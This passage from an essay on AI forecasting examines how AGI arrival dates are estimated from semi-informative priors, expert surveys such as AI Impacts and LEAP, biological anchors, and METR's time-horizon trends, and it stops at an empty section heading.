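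In 2021 Tom Davidson published a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy that replaced this 50% with a figure based on other technologies. He considered, for example, ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build, and developments that transform work and society. From these he judged that the chance of achieving AGI in the first year was between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, with 1 in 300 as his central value. By AGI he meant programs that can do nearly any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

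Davidson calls the result a *semi-informative prior*. A prior is a probability that someone assigns before seeing further evidence, and this one is only partly informed because it leaves out how AI works. Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors*, a guide to the method, describes it as a generalisation of Laplace's rule. If the chance in the first year is 1/*X*, the simplest version gives a chance of *m*/(*n* + *m* + *X* − 1) within the next *m* years. Setting *X* to 2 gives Laplace's rule. The table applies the formula to a forecaster in 2026.

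| Chance of success in the first year | By 2036, counting from 1956 | By 2036, counting from 2012 | By 2050, counting from 1956 | By 2050, counting from 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 12% | 40% | 25% | 62% |
| 1 in 100 | 6% | 8% | 12% | 18% |
| 1 in 300 | 3% | 3% | 6% | 7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 1% | 2% | 2% |

With Davidson's central value, the start date hardly matters, because 300 is much larger than 70 or 14. The answer depends instead on the chance of success in the first year. That is also a judgment, but people can at least debate it by asking how often comparable technologies have succeeded.

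Davidson also tried counting attempts by researchers' work and by computing power. Both were growing fast, so these counts put an unusually large share of all attempts in the near future. His central estimate for AGI by 2036 was 4% counting calendar years, 8% counting years of work by researchers, and 15% counting increases in computing power. After weighting these methods and allowing for the possibility that AGI is impossible, he arrived at about 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other choices he found plausible gave estimates from 1% to 18% by 2036.

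These figures are the probabilities that someone would assign if they had gone into isolation in 1956 and heard only, once a year, how much effort had gone into AI and that AGI had not arrived. Davidson meant them as a starting point for people who know more, such as that ChatGPT exists, so quoting his 8% as a forecast would be a mistake.

A reader commenting on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, the version of Epoch's guide on the forum LessWrong, objected that AI research has no clear-cut "first trial" and called the method useless. The comparison with repeated trials is strained, because a year of failed research may bring a field closer to success, whereas a losing lottery ticket brings its buyer no closer to winning. Davidson replies that the method doesn't require the comparison to be literally true, and that his choice of inputs affects the result far more than the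 mathematical form does. "Useless" also seems too harsh, since the method gives someone who knows almost nothing a reason to prefer an estimate of 8% to one of 90%.

### Nobody knows which abilities are enough

A forecaster needs to know what AI still lacks to say how far away AGI is. Nobody has a list of the abilities that would be enough for AI to outperform humans, or is sure that the available tests measure the abilities we do know about. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), a research agenda, points out that intelligence is hard to define and measure even in people.

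According to Sarma and colleagues, the central disagreement in AGI forecasting is arguably whether current methods will reach AGI if companies keep adding data and computing power. People who think they will point out that performance has improved predictably as systems have grown by several orders of magnitude, and they see no reason in principle for this to stop. Others think that current systems lack something essential, such as an understanding of cause and effect. Some of them also doubt that current systems could invent methods to supply it, in which case human researchers would have to.

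Test scores don't settle whether AI will outperform humans. MMLU, a test of expert knowledge in 57 subjects, appeared in 2020, when the language model GPT-3 scored about 43% and human experts about 90%. Three years later GPT-4 scored 86.4%, but it couldn't do the jobs of experts in 57 fields. It may also have seen some of the questions in training. When researchers removed one of the possible answers from a question, GPT-4 correctly guessed the missing text 57% of the time.

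Even people who use AI at work can misjudge how much it helps them. Sarma and colleagues describe a randomised trial by METR in which experienced programmers worked 19% more slowly with AI tools, though they believed the tools had made them 20% faster. METR published the trial in 2025 and the tools have changed since, so the figure may no longer hold. But the trial still shows why neither a test score nor a user's impression is a reliable guide to performance at work.

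Even with perfect tests, we could not be sure how close a system is to AGI. Sarma and colleagues note that a system that beats humans in 80% of domains may be very close to AGI or very far from it. If it fails in the rest because it can't learn from experience on the job, a single discovery might fix all of them. But if each remaining domain needs a different ability, the last 20% could take longer than the first 80%.

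A good reply is that we can test for the result without knowing what produces it. A driving examiner doesn't need a theory of which mental abilities driving requires, because she can watch the learner drive. Employers can likewise give AI a job and see whether it does the job well. If it does so for a year without anyone checking its work, it has the abilities the job needs.

This works better for recognising AGI than for predicting it. The examiner can tell a learner isn't ready today, but not how many more lessons he needs. If she tested him every month, she could follow his improvement, and researchers do something similar when they measure AI on longer and longer tasks. To predict a date, they still have to assume that progress will continue on tasks harder than any AI has done so far.

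Evidence can also reduce this kind of ignorance. Sarma and colleagues suggest watching systems that cost $10 billion or more to train. If those systems cope with unfamiliar problems and long chains of reasoning, that would greatly strengthen the case that current methods are enough. If they stay unreliable despite the extra computing power, current methods probably lack something.

### Knowing AI is not the same as knowing how to forecast

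People become good forecasters by making predictions, finding out how they did and adjusting. AI researchers get quick feedback on their experiments, but not on their forecasts for 2045, and superforecasters built their record mostly on short-range questions. So we have no proven experts to defer to for forecasts decades ahead.

Nuño Sempere's *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* quotes *Superforecasting* (2015) by Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research made superforecasters famous. Tetlock saw no evidence that political or economic forecasters could predict anything ten years ahead "beyond the excruciatingly obvious", apart from lucky hits. In his earlier research, experts' accuracy had declined towards chance by five years ahead.

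Sempere, himself a forecaster, adds that success at short-range questions may teach people the wrong habits. "Things will change more slowly than you think" is good advice for forecasting next year but possibly bad advice for the next thirty. Rare events make this problem worse. Suppose a pandemic has a 2% chance of starting in any year. Under the usual scoring, a forecaster who says 2% every year loses a little in each year without a pandemic, while one who says 0% loses nothing. There is a 67% chance of twenty such years in a row, after which the forecaster who ruled out pandemics has the better record.

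AI researchers face a different problem in forecasting AI. Fisher and Severini argue that disagreements about its future are often about history and philosophy rather than technology, such as whether intelligence requires biology and whether technological progress tends to accelerate or level off. Someone can be excellent at training neural networks without having studied either question. Sarma and colleagues also cite an analysis of 95 past predictions in which experts' dates for AI looked no different from non-experts' dates.

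The best objection is that some long-range forecasts have done reasonably well. Sempere cites a 2023 study in which experts predicted slow-moving political developments 25 years ahead. Their average squared error was 0.07, where 0 is perfect and answering 50% to every question gives 0.25. But the score is hard to interpret without knowing how common the events were. If only 8% of them happened, a forecaster who answered 8% every time would also have scored about 0.07. The result also may not apply to AI, which has changed quickly over the past few years.

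Sempere also quotes Dan Luu's review of well-known futurists' predictions. The more accurate futurists knew their subjects deeply and learned from their mistakes. Those who applied one big idea to everything, such as the supreme importance of Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip), did badly even if the idea was right. This is some evidence that knowing AI well helps forecasters who also check their past predictions.

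Forecasters may have skill even if it is unproven, so the argument from lack of feedback doesn't show that all forecasts are equally bad. But without feedback, a forecaster's job or tournament record isn't enough to justify trusting her confident predictions, so we have to look at her reasons.

### What follows from not knowing

Not knowing when AI will outperform humans is no reason to conclude that it must be a long way off, though many people do. Saying that it is far off means giving it a low probability in the near future, and a very low probability is a confident claim. Someone who puts the chance of AGI by 2036 at 1% is 99% sure that nobody will build it by then, and a lack of knowledge can't justify that much certainty.

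*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) makes a confident forecast in its title, but it also explains why it is hard to be certain that a technology won't arrive. Proving that it won't requires showing that every possible design will fail, including designs nobody has imagined yet. Even an excellent argument that language models can't become AGI would leave open whether something else could.

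Decades of failure don't justify predicting a late date by themselves either. If AGI is given a 1-in-300 chance of arriving in the first year of research, Davidson's formula puts its chance of arriving within 16 years of 1956, when research began, at 5.1%. After 64 years without success, the chance for the next 16 years is still 4.2%. The later estimate is low mostly because of the initial assumption that AGI would take centuries.

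Physics does not rule out an early date either. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites a calculation that computing power could not keep doubling every 18 months past 2250. That limit is too distant to much affect forecasts of AGI.

The opposite inference, from "nobody can rule it out" to "it will happen soon", is just as bad, because nobody can rule out an event with a 2% chance. Fisher and Severini contrast Vinge, who thought a technological transformation of humanity was inevitable, with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who thought it likely if current trends in technology continued and AI far more capable than people was technically possible. Bostrom expected both conditions to hold but saw no guarantee of either.

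People also argue that AI keeps surprising the experts, so AGI could arrive any day. Sempere notes that hardly anyone foresaw the rise of large language models. That should make forecasters suspect they haven't thought of every way AI could develop. But an unforeseen obstacle would also surprise them, and it would delay AGI.

Complete ignorance about when AGI will arrive doesn't determine a probability, because two people could assign different probabilities and both claim to be neutral. One might spread her probability evenly over the next hundred years, which gives the next ten years 10%. The other might think AGI equally likely to take one to ten years, ten to a hundred, or a hundred to a thousand, which gives the next ten years about 33%.

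The four arguments support a wide spread of dates for AGI, with a real chance that it arrives in the next ten years, a real chance that it takes many decades, and some chance that it never arrives. They don't prove that narrower forecasts are wrong. A forecaster who is nearly certain that AGI will arrive by 2030 may be right, but she needs strong evidence that current methods are enough and that no serious obstacle remains. Someone who gives AGI a 1% chance by 2050 needs equally strong evidence that something will stop it.

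Giving up on probabilities wouldn't remove the uncertainty. Sempere warns that alternatives such as scenario planning, in which planners describe several possible futures and prepare for each, could rest on an even stronger assumption, that the planners know roughly what is coming. An official who won't estimate the probability of AGI by 2035 still has to decide how much to spend preparing for it, and she can't do that sensibly without some idea of how likely it is.

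## How people are asked for dates, and how to read their answers

An official who wants a probability of human-level AI by 2035 will probably look first at expert surveys, which people usually quote as a single date. The latest AI Impacts survey gives 2042 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). AI Impacts calculated this date from many researchers' answers to two versions of a question, and other sensible ways of asking and calculating can move such a date by a decade or more.

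### From three answers to a curve

For the latest round, in December 2024, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in 2023 at five leading AI conferences or in a leading machine-learning journal. Portfolio reports that 2,052 people replied, about 10%. AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake and analysed the other 1,580.

The 2023 round had 2,778 respondents and asked nearly identical questions. To keep the survey short, AI Impacts put most questions to a random subset of respondents. According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 1,714 people answered the question about HLMI and 774 answered the one about full automation of labor (FAOL). Because assignment was random, each group should resemble the whole sample.

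Each respondent gave three points on a probability distribution over dates. For HLMI, half saw three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and wrote how many years it would take for the chance of HLMI to reach each one. The other half saw three periods (10, 20 and 40 years) and wrote the chance of HLMI within each. Respondents kept the same version throughout the survey.

Three points leave most years blank. To fill them in, AI Impacts fits a *gamma distribution* to each person's answers. In this family of curves, the chance that the event happens about *t* years from now is proportional to

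*t*^(*k* − 1) × *e*^(−*t*/*θ*)

The number *k* sets the shape of the curve, and *θ* stretches it over more or fewer years. AI Impacts chooses the *k* and *θ* that minimise the squared gaps between the curve's probabilities and the person's own.

In 2023, the median answers among people who named years were a 10% chance of HLMI within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. For someone who gave these answers, a gamma curve with *k* = 1.5 and *θ* = 16.9 years is a close fit, giving 10%, 50% and 88% at those dates.

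Other answers fit badly, because a curve with two adjustable numbers can't match every set of three points. Tom Adamczewski, who reanalysed the 2023 answers for AI Impacts, estimated that more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor. One respondent gave an event a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. But the combined forecast barely changed when Adamczewski used curves that pass exactly through all three points, so the choice of curve is a weak reason to distrust the survey's dates.

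Another problem is that every gamma curve eventually reaches 100%. A researcher who thinks there is a 20% chance that HLMI never arrives can't name a year by which it has a 90% chance of arriving, and any curve AI Impacts fits to her answers will convert "never" into a very distant date. Some respondents wrote enormous numbers, though it is unclear what they meant by them. These answers pushed the mean for the 90% date to about 457,000 years, which is why analysts don't average the dates themselves.

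### Asking for a year or for a probability

The two versions of the HLMI question ought to produce the same forecast. These are the median answers from 2023, before any curve-fitting.

| Asked for a number of years | Median answer | Asked for a probability | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until a 10% chance | 5 years | Within 10 years | 10% |
| Until a 50% chance | 20 years | Within 20 years | 30% |
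| Until a 90% chance | 50 years | Within 40 years | 50% |

People asked to name a year gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance within 20 years. People asked for the probability within 20 years gave only 30%, and didn't reach 50% until 40 years. After fitting and averaging the curves, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a 50% chance within 17 years for the first version of the question and within 34 years for the second. Weighting the two versions equally gives 24 years, which leads to the published date of 2047.

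This is a framing effect, since the two groups differed only in how AI Impacts worded their question. It also appears for single occupations. Adamczewski found that people asked about the year 2043 gave a median 50% chance that machines could do a retail salesperson's job by then, while about 85% of people asked to name the year for a 50% chance named 2043 or earlier. For FAOL, people asked to name years put a 10% chance 40 years away, while people asked for the chance within 50 years also gave 10%.

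AI Impacts doesn't know which version is more accurate. The gap may arise because people who are unsure tend to write small numbers, which give an early date when the question asks for years and a late one when it asks for a probability. The 90% question may also push people towards earlier dates, because it asks when they will be nearly certain, whereas someone asked about a 40-year period can just write 15%. The survey can't test either explanation.

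The 17-year difference between the versions is larger than the 13 years by which the HLMI date moved between the 2022 and 2023 rounds. The movement is still real, because both rounds used both versions, and its direction is more trustworthy than either date. Even the later of the two 2023 answers, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 answer of 37 years.

The small change in dates for nearer milestones is harder to explain. Respondents also estimated when AI would be able to do narrower tasks, such as folding laundry. For the 32 tasks that appeared in both rounds, the dates moved only one year earlier on average. From 2016 to 2023, the dates moved later for 15 of the 18 tasks that AI Impacts compared, even though the HLMI date moved earlier. Researchers evidently don't estimate the HLMI date by adding up the steps on the way to it. Many may be reporting a general impression of how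 fast AI is moving, which ChatGPT had just changed.

AI Impacts also asked a more indirect question: how much of the distance to human-level performance had researchers' own area of AI covered since they started working in it? An area that had covered a fifth of the distance in five years would need another twenty at the same pace. The median projection was 19 years, fairly close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 years for FAOL. This method assumes steady progress, but 60% of respondents said that progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the area.

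### Combining many forecasts into one

Suppose two people answer a survey. Ann gives AI a 50% chance of outperforming humans by 2030 and a 90% chance by 2040. Bob gives it 10% by 2030, 20% by 2040 and 50% by 2070. We could average their median dates, 2030 and 2070, and report 2050.

AI Impacts instead averages the probabilities for each year. For Ann and Bob, the average is 30% by 2030 and 55% by 2040. If it rises evenly between those years, it reaches 50% in 2038. By 2050, the date we got from averaging the medians, it has passed 60%.

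If a reader thinks Ann and Bob are equally likely to be right about how AI works, it makes sense to give their probabilities equal weight by averaging them. Averaging the dates has no such justification, and a single respondent who writes "a million years" would make the average useless.

The averaged curve can still look strange, because people like Ann supply most of the probability in the early years and people like Bob hold the average down for a long time afterwards. In Adamczewski's reanalysis, the averaged 2023 curve for FAOL reaches 20% in 2051, 50% in 2110 (the published date is 2116) and 80% only in 2843. The 80% date is so late because respondents are split, not because many of them had that year in mind. For 2100, one large group puts the chance of FAOL near zero and another puts it near 100%. For 2500, a majority is almost certain that FAOL will have happened, but a minority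 with very low probabilities still keeps the average down.

Adamczewski prefers to take the median probability for each year, which describes the respondent in the middle. This produces a narrower distribution, since a minority with extreme views loses its influence once the majority is confident. He rates the effect on the results as high, but has "very low" confidence that the change is an improvement. The median suits a reader who wants to know what a typical researcher thinks. It is less suitable for deciding what to believe, because it ignores how far the other respondents are from the middle.

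A third method gives more weight to extreme probabilities. For two forecasters, we convert their probabilities to odds, multiply the odds, take the square root, and convert the result back to a probability. If one forecaster says 1% and the other says 10%, this gives 3.2%, while a simple average gives 5.5%. If the first forecaster instead says 0.1%, a probability ten times lower, this method gives 1.0%, while the average hardly changes, at 5.05%. But the method fails if anyone answers 0% or 100%, as many of the survey's respondents did. It would also give great influence to people who wrote extreme numbers carelessly.

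A combined curve doesn't show how much researchers disagree. The narrow band around the HLMI curve in the 2023 chart shows how precisely the survey measured the average, not the range of expert opinion. It was narrower than in 2022 because more people answered, not because they agreed more. When Adamczewski combined the answers on tasks and occupations, the middle half of respondents put the chance of full automation by 2048 anywhere from 1% to 60%.

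Researchers may not realise how far apart they are. In the 2023 survey, 44% of those who answered a question about how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher on when HLMI would exist said "not much", and only 10% said "a lot". Yet among people who named a year for a 50% chance of HLMI, the middle 70% of answers ranged from 7 to 50 years away.

### Who answers

Critics of the AI Impacts survey suspect that people who take advanced AI seriously are more likely to respond. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, defends it in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, mainly against the charge that such a bias inflates its estimates of the risk of catastrophe. The same kind of bias could affect the dates respondents forecast, since people who find the subject silly might both expect HLMI later and ignore the survey invitation.

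Grace's team tries to prevent this by contacting every author it can find, paying respondents about $50 each, and describing the topic only as "the future of AI progress". In 2023, 15% of those contacted took the survey. That is below the median of 26% in an analysis of 199 surveys, but above the roughly 10% that the same analysis implies for a survey sent to more than 20,000 people. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end.

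*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* also compared respondents with people who hadn't replied. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia responded at 84% of the overall rate, and those who did respond expected HLMI 11 years earlier than other respondents. The sample therefore leans slightly towards late dates. It also includes few staff from the leading AI companies, which probably has the same effect if they expect faster progress than academics do.

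Comparisons of this kind can detect whether people who replied differ in nationality or gender from those who didn't, but they can't directly detect whether the two groups differ in opinion. We can still work out how much a difference in opinion could affect the results. Grace notes that only 10.3% of respondents had a particular interest in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, the group most likely to include AI-safety enthusiasts. Even if all of them had given the earliest dates in the survey, removing them would only move the median to the current 55th percentile.

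The possible bias in the other direction is larger. Grace mentions a "tiny informal poll" suggesting that perhaps 10% of non-respondents didn't respond because of their opinions. She doubts the figure and thinks the effect would be small even if it were right. But 10% of the non-respondents in 2023 would be around 1,600 people, more than half as many as the 2,778 who answered. If all of them expected HLMI later than every actual respondent, the median with them included would fall at roughly the 80th percentile of the actual responses. Among people who named years, that would put the 50% date between 20 and 50 years away, instead of at 20.

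That is a worst case based on a doubtful number, and some of the people who refuse on principle may expect HLMI soon. Still, the dates could be heavily biased even with a low drop-out rate and a vague invitation. The unknown bias might make the survey's dates much too early, even though the known biases make them slightly too late.

### Asking the same people again

AI Impacts draws up a new list of researchers for each round, so a change in the forecast dates could come partly from a change in who answered. The Forecasting Research Institute avoids this by asking the same people again in its LEAP panel. In the panel's eighth wave, between 20 April and 11 May 2026, it repeated a question from the previous summer about how large AI's impact would be by 2040, on a scale of increasingly important technologies. It could match the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both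 times.

Among these participants, the experts' average forecast rose by 0.20 of a level and the superforecasters' by 0.39. About three-quarters stayed within one level of their first forecast, while 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one. A survey with new respondents each time would have shown the small average increase, but not that some people had changed their minds substantially in opposite directions.

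LEAP also asks experts for full probability distributions, which let Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues attribute half of the variation in the forecasts to disagreement among the experts and half to each expert's own uncertainty.

They measured spread as variance, the average squared distance from the mean. In a hypothetical panel, half the members centre their forecasts on 2040 and half on 2060, and each member's distribution has a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 10 years. The members' individual uncertainty contributes 10², or 100, to the panel's variance. The two centres each lie 10 years from the overall mean of 2050, so disagreement between members contributes another 100. The total variance is 200, which gives a standard deviation of about 14 years.

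If everyone on this panel came to agree on 2050 without becoming any more certain, the standard deviation would fall from 14 years to 10, a reduction of only 29%, although disagreement made up half of the variance. Agreement among experts would therefore do less to produce a useful date than "half the variation" suggests.

Agreement may also be hard to produce. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this with an *adversarial collaboration*, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the project, which brought together 22 people with opposing views on whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The concerned group, all experts in relevant fields, put the chance at 20%, while the sceptics, most of them superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

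The participants searched for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about the risk. Neither group moved much towards the other during the project. They expected the answer to one of the best questions they found to narrow the 20-percentage-point gap between the groups by only about 1 point.

The collaboration was about catastrophe rather than dates, and its 22 participants were picked for their opposing views, so they aren't typical forecasters. People might agree more easily on when AI will outperform humans, since new systems provide relevant evidence every few months. But the result counts against the idea that optimists and pessimists disagree mainly because they haven't heard each other's arguments.

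### Forecasting what the panel will say

*Introducing LEAP*, the institute's 2025 announcement of the project, reports that the average expert in the first wave gave a 23% chance to "rapid" progress by 2030. In that scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer. The experts gave 28% to "slow" progress, in which AI remains a useful assistant.

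*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the institute presented predicted percentages of panelists as probabilities. The survey (LEAP) had asked what percentage of its panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for the progress that had occurred.

Two people could both answer 23% when only one of them thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance of happening. That person might see a 23% chance of progress so fast that every panelist would choose "rapid", and otherwise expect nobody to choose it. The other might be sure that AI in 2030 will be hard to classify, with cures for cancer but no great novels, and that 23% of the panel will call this "rapid".

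In general, the right answer to LEAP's question is the average share of votes across possible futures, weighted by their probability. Suppose a panelist thinks rapid progress has a 50% chance, and expects 60% of the panel to vote for it if it happens and 10% if it doesn't. She should answer 35% (0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 10%), which the announcement would have reported as a 35% chance of rapid progress.

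The objection is correct about what the wording means, but we can't infer from it how far the published figures are from the experts' real probabilities. Many panelists may have ignored the odd wording and written how likely they thought each scenario was. The institute could have avoided the problem by reporting expected shares of votes.

LEAP's later question about AGI is better in this respect. It asks for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panelists will agree that AGI exists. That will either happen or not, so a probability is the right kind of answer. But the answer is still a forecast of opinion, so someone who expects AGI in 2045 but thinks most of the panel will accept it only in 2050 should answer 2050. LEAP is also a three-year project, so there will be no panel to vote in 2050 unless someone revives it.

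### When the "if" disappears

The AGI question had two parts. Panelists first gave the probability that a majority would agree before 2100, and the median expert said 80%. They then forecast when this would happen, assuming that it would.

The Forecasting Research Institute's summary puts these results under a heading that gives 2050 as the experts' median date and leaves out the condition. The text below states the condition, but someone who reads only the heading will think that experts give AGI a 50% chance by 2050. To remove the condition, we multiply each of the experts' conditional probabilities by 80%.

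| By | If AGI comes before 2100 | Without that assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| End of 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The unconditional median is the year in which the right-hand column reaches 50%. The conditional probability is then 62.5%, because 0.8 × 62.5% is 50%. That is halfway between the conditional probabilities for 2050 and 2065, so the median is near 2057 if the probability rises evenly between those years. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a conditional median of 2047, which implies an unconditional chance of 40% by 2047.

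These calculations treat the panel's medians as one person's beliefs, but the median answers to the two parts may come from different people. Here is an invented panel of three.

| Panelist | AGI before 2100 | By 2050, if before 2100 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 95% | 50% | 47.5% |
| Second | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| Third | 40% | 90% | 36% |

The medians of the first two columns of percentages are 80% and 50%, as in the real panel. Multiplying them gives 40%, but the median of the panelists' own probabilities for 2050 is 36%. If the second panelist had said 70% instead of 20%, and the third had said 20% instead of 90%, the medians of the two columns would be the same, but the median probability for 2050 would be 47.5%.

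Multiplying the medians gives exactly the right answer if panelists rank in the same order on how confident they are that AGI will come before 2100 and on how soon they expect it. The real panel probably comes fairly close to this, since someone who sees few obstacles to AGI has reason to give high answers to both parts. So 40% by 2050 is a reasonable estimate, though it could be off by several points. The institute could get the exact figure by multiplying each panelist's two answers before taking the median.

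Comparing LEAP with AI Impacts requires the same care. In its HLMI question, AI Impacts asks respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption, so their date is also conditional, but on a different assumption. Nobody asked those respondents how likely a disruption was, so we can't convert their date into an unconditional one the way we can for LEAP.

### The most likely year

Forecasters sometimes name the year they think an event is most likely to happen. This is the *mode* of their probability distribution, and in AI forecasts it usually comes earlier than the median.

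Suppose AI has a 5% chance of outperforming humans next year, and the same chance in each later year if it hasn't done so already. The chance that it first does so in the second year is 0.95 × 5%, or 4.75%, because there is a 95% chance that it doesn't in the first. The chance is about 4.5% for the third year and keeps falling after that. Next year is therefore the most likely year, even though there is a 95% chance that it won't happen then. The median is the fourteenth year, because the chance that AI still hasn't outperformed humans is 51% after thirteen years (0.95 to the thirteenth power) and 49% after fourteen.

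If the yearly chance rises at first, as it would if AI needed several more advances, the mode comes later than next year. It can still fall well before the median, because the event can't happen in the past but could take a century or more, which leaves a long tail of late dates. In a gamma curve with *k* above 1, the mode is (*k* − 1) × *θ*. For the curve fitted earlier to the answers of 5, 20 and 50 years, the mode is about 8 years and the median is 20. A respondent with those beliefs in 2023 could have answered either "most likely around 2031" or "a 50% chance by 2043".

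A real forecast has the same shape. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander gives a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045 that AI will be intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. That averages 3.6 percentage points a year between 2027 and 2034, but only 2.3 between 2034 and 2045. Unless one later year stands out, his most likely year comes before his median of 2034. A journalist who compared his most likely year with the median of another forecaster who held identical beliefs could wrongly report that the two disagreed by several years.

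## Dates derived from trends and models

Forecasters such as Kokotajlo calculate dates from measured trends. They still have to guess some inputs, but readers can change any guess and see how far the date moves.

### Starting from the brain

In 2020, AI systems could do so little work on their own that forecasters had hardly any trend to extrapolate. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, extrapolated computing power instead. In her *Draft report on AI timelines*, she used "biological anchors" to roughly estimate how many arithmetic operations it would take to train an AI that would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did.

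The simplest anchor is a human lifetime. If a brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second, it does about 10²⁴ in its first thirty years, or about 10⁹ seconds. Cotra's largest anchor is the work done by all the nervous systems in our evolutionary history, which she put at about 10⁴¹ operations. Her other anchors combined the size of a brain-like network with guesses about how much data it would need. She gave each anchor a weight, then estimated when someone could afford that much computing, allowing for cheaper hardware, better algorithms and bigger budgets. Her median date was about 2050.

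The two extremes differ by a factor of 10¹⁷, so the answer depends heavily on the weights. By 2022 companies had trained models with more than 10²⁴ operations, but none could do what a thirty-year-old can, so a lifetime's worth of computing was not enough with the methods of the time.

Cotra underestimated how fast algorithms would improve. She assumed that the computing needed for a given result would halve every two to three years, but a 2024 estimate for language models put the halving time at about eight months. Over ten years, halving every two and a half years reduces the computing needed by a factor of 16, while halving every eight months reduces it by a factor of about 33,000. In 2022 Cotra moved her median forecast to 2040.

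Sarma and colleagues report that the central estimates from models based on computing power now fall in the 2030s. They think trends in computing power help predict AI progress, because those trends follow from the economics of hardware, but they note that the most influential models lack independent validation. Forecasters now also have a more direct measure of what AI can do.

### How METR measures a time horizon

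A *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced METR's method for measuring it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They collected 170 tasks, mostly in software. One of the shortest, picking out which of four files is a shell script, takes three seconds. Making a program for testing trading strategies run much faster takes eight hours.

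METR paid professionals with about five years' experience to attempt most of the tasks, and averaged the times of those who succeeded. (It used the geometric mean, which limits the influence of very slow attempts.) For 21 tasks it relied on researchers' estimates. It then ran each AI about eight times on every task and fitted a curve to the successes and failures. If a task takes a person time *t*, the curve gives the AI's chance of success as

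1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

METR chooses the *h* and *β* that best match each AI's results. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. *β* determines how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people. AI agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. An AI's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do one each.

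The horizon was 2 seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, and 110 minutes for o3, released in April 2025. Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date, which corresponds to a constant doubling time. They estimated the doubling time at 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

### From a doubling time to a date

To turn this trend into a date, we need a starting value, a doubling time and a threshold. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, was about 12 hours. A working month, about 167 hours, is 13.9 times as long, or 3.8 doublings away. A working year of 2,000 hours is 7.4 doublings away. Multiplying the number of doublings by the doubling time gives the wait.

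| Doubling time | Period it describes | Horizon of a working month | Horizon of a working year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | Since 2024 | January 2027 | November 2027 |
| 131 days | Since 2023 | June 2027 | September 2028 |
| 207 days | 2019 to early 2025 | April 2028 | April 2030 |

The two shorter doubling times come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which used a larger set of tasks. The choice among the three doubling times shifts the projected date for tasks that take a working month by 15 months, and for tasks that take a working year by 29 months, because the error grows with every doubling.

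A mistake in the starting value changes the dates less. If AI's true time horizon were only a tenth of what METR measured, each date would be 3.3 doublings later, which is about ten months at the fastest rate and 23 at the slowest. In March 2026 METR corrected a curve-fitting error that had inflated recent horizons by up to a quarter. At these rates, the correction makes the dates one to two months later.

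The faster doubling times describe recent progress better, but they rest on fewer models. Kwa and colleagues had only seven leading models for their 2024 to early 2025 trend, and said they had low confidence in it. In August 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the doubling time was around 135 days for that year, 185 for 2024 and 210 historically. He had thought an 8-hour horizon was possible by then, and was less impressed by progress than he might have been. A later fit to METR's data, which the writer Dror Poleg charts, gives a doubling time of 129 days since 2023 and 188 over the whole period.

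Progress has already outpaced the slow trend once. A METR employee wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that the best model had a horizon of about five hours in early 2026, and that the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Then Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February. From there, even a doubling time of 207 days leads to 20 hours by July. This higher starting point is also why the table's slowest date for the working month, April 2028, is more than a year earlier than the mid-2029 date that Kwa and colleagues calculated from the same doubling time.

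### What the calculation leaves out

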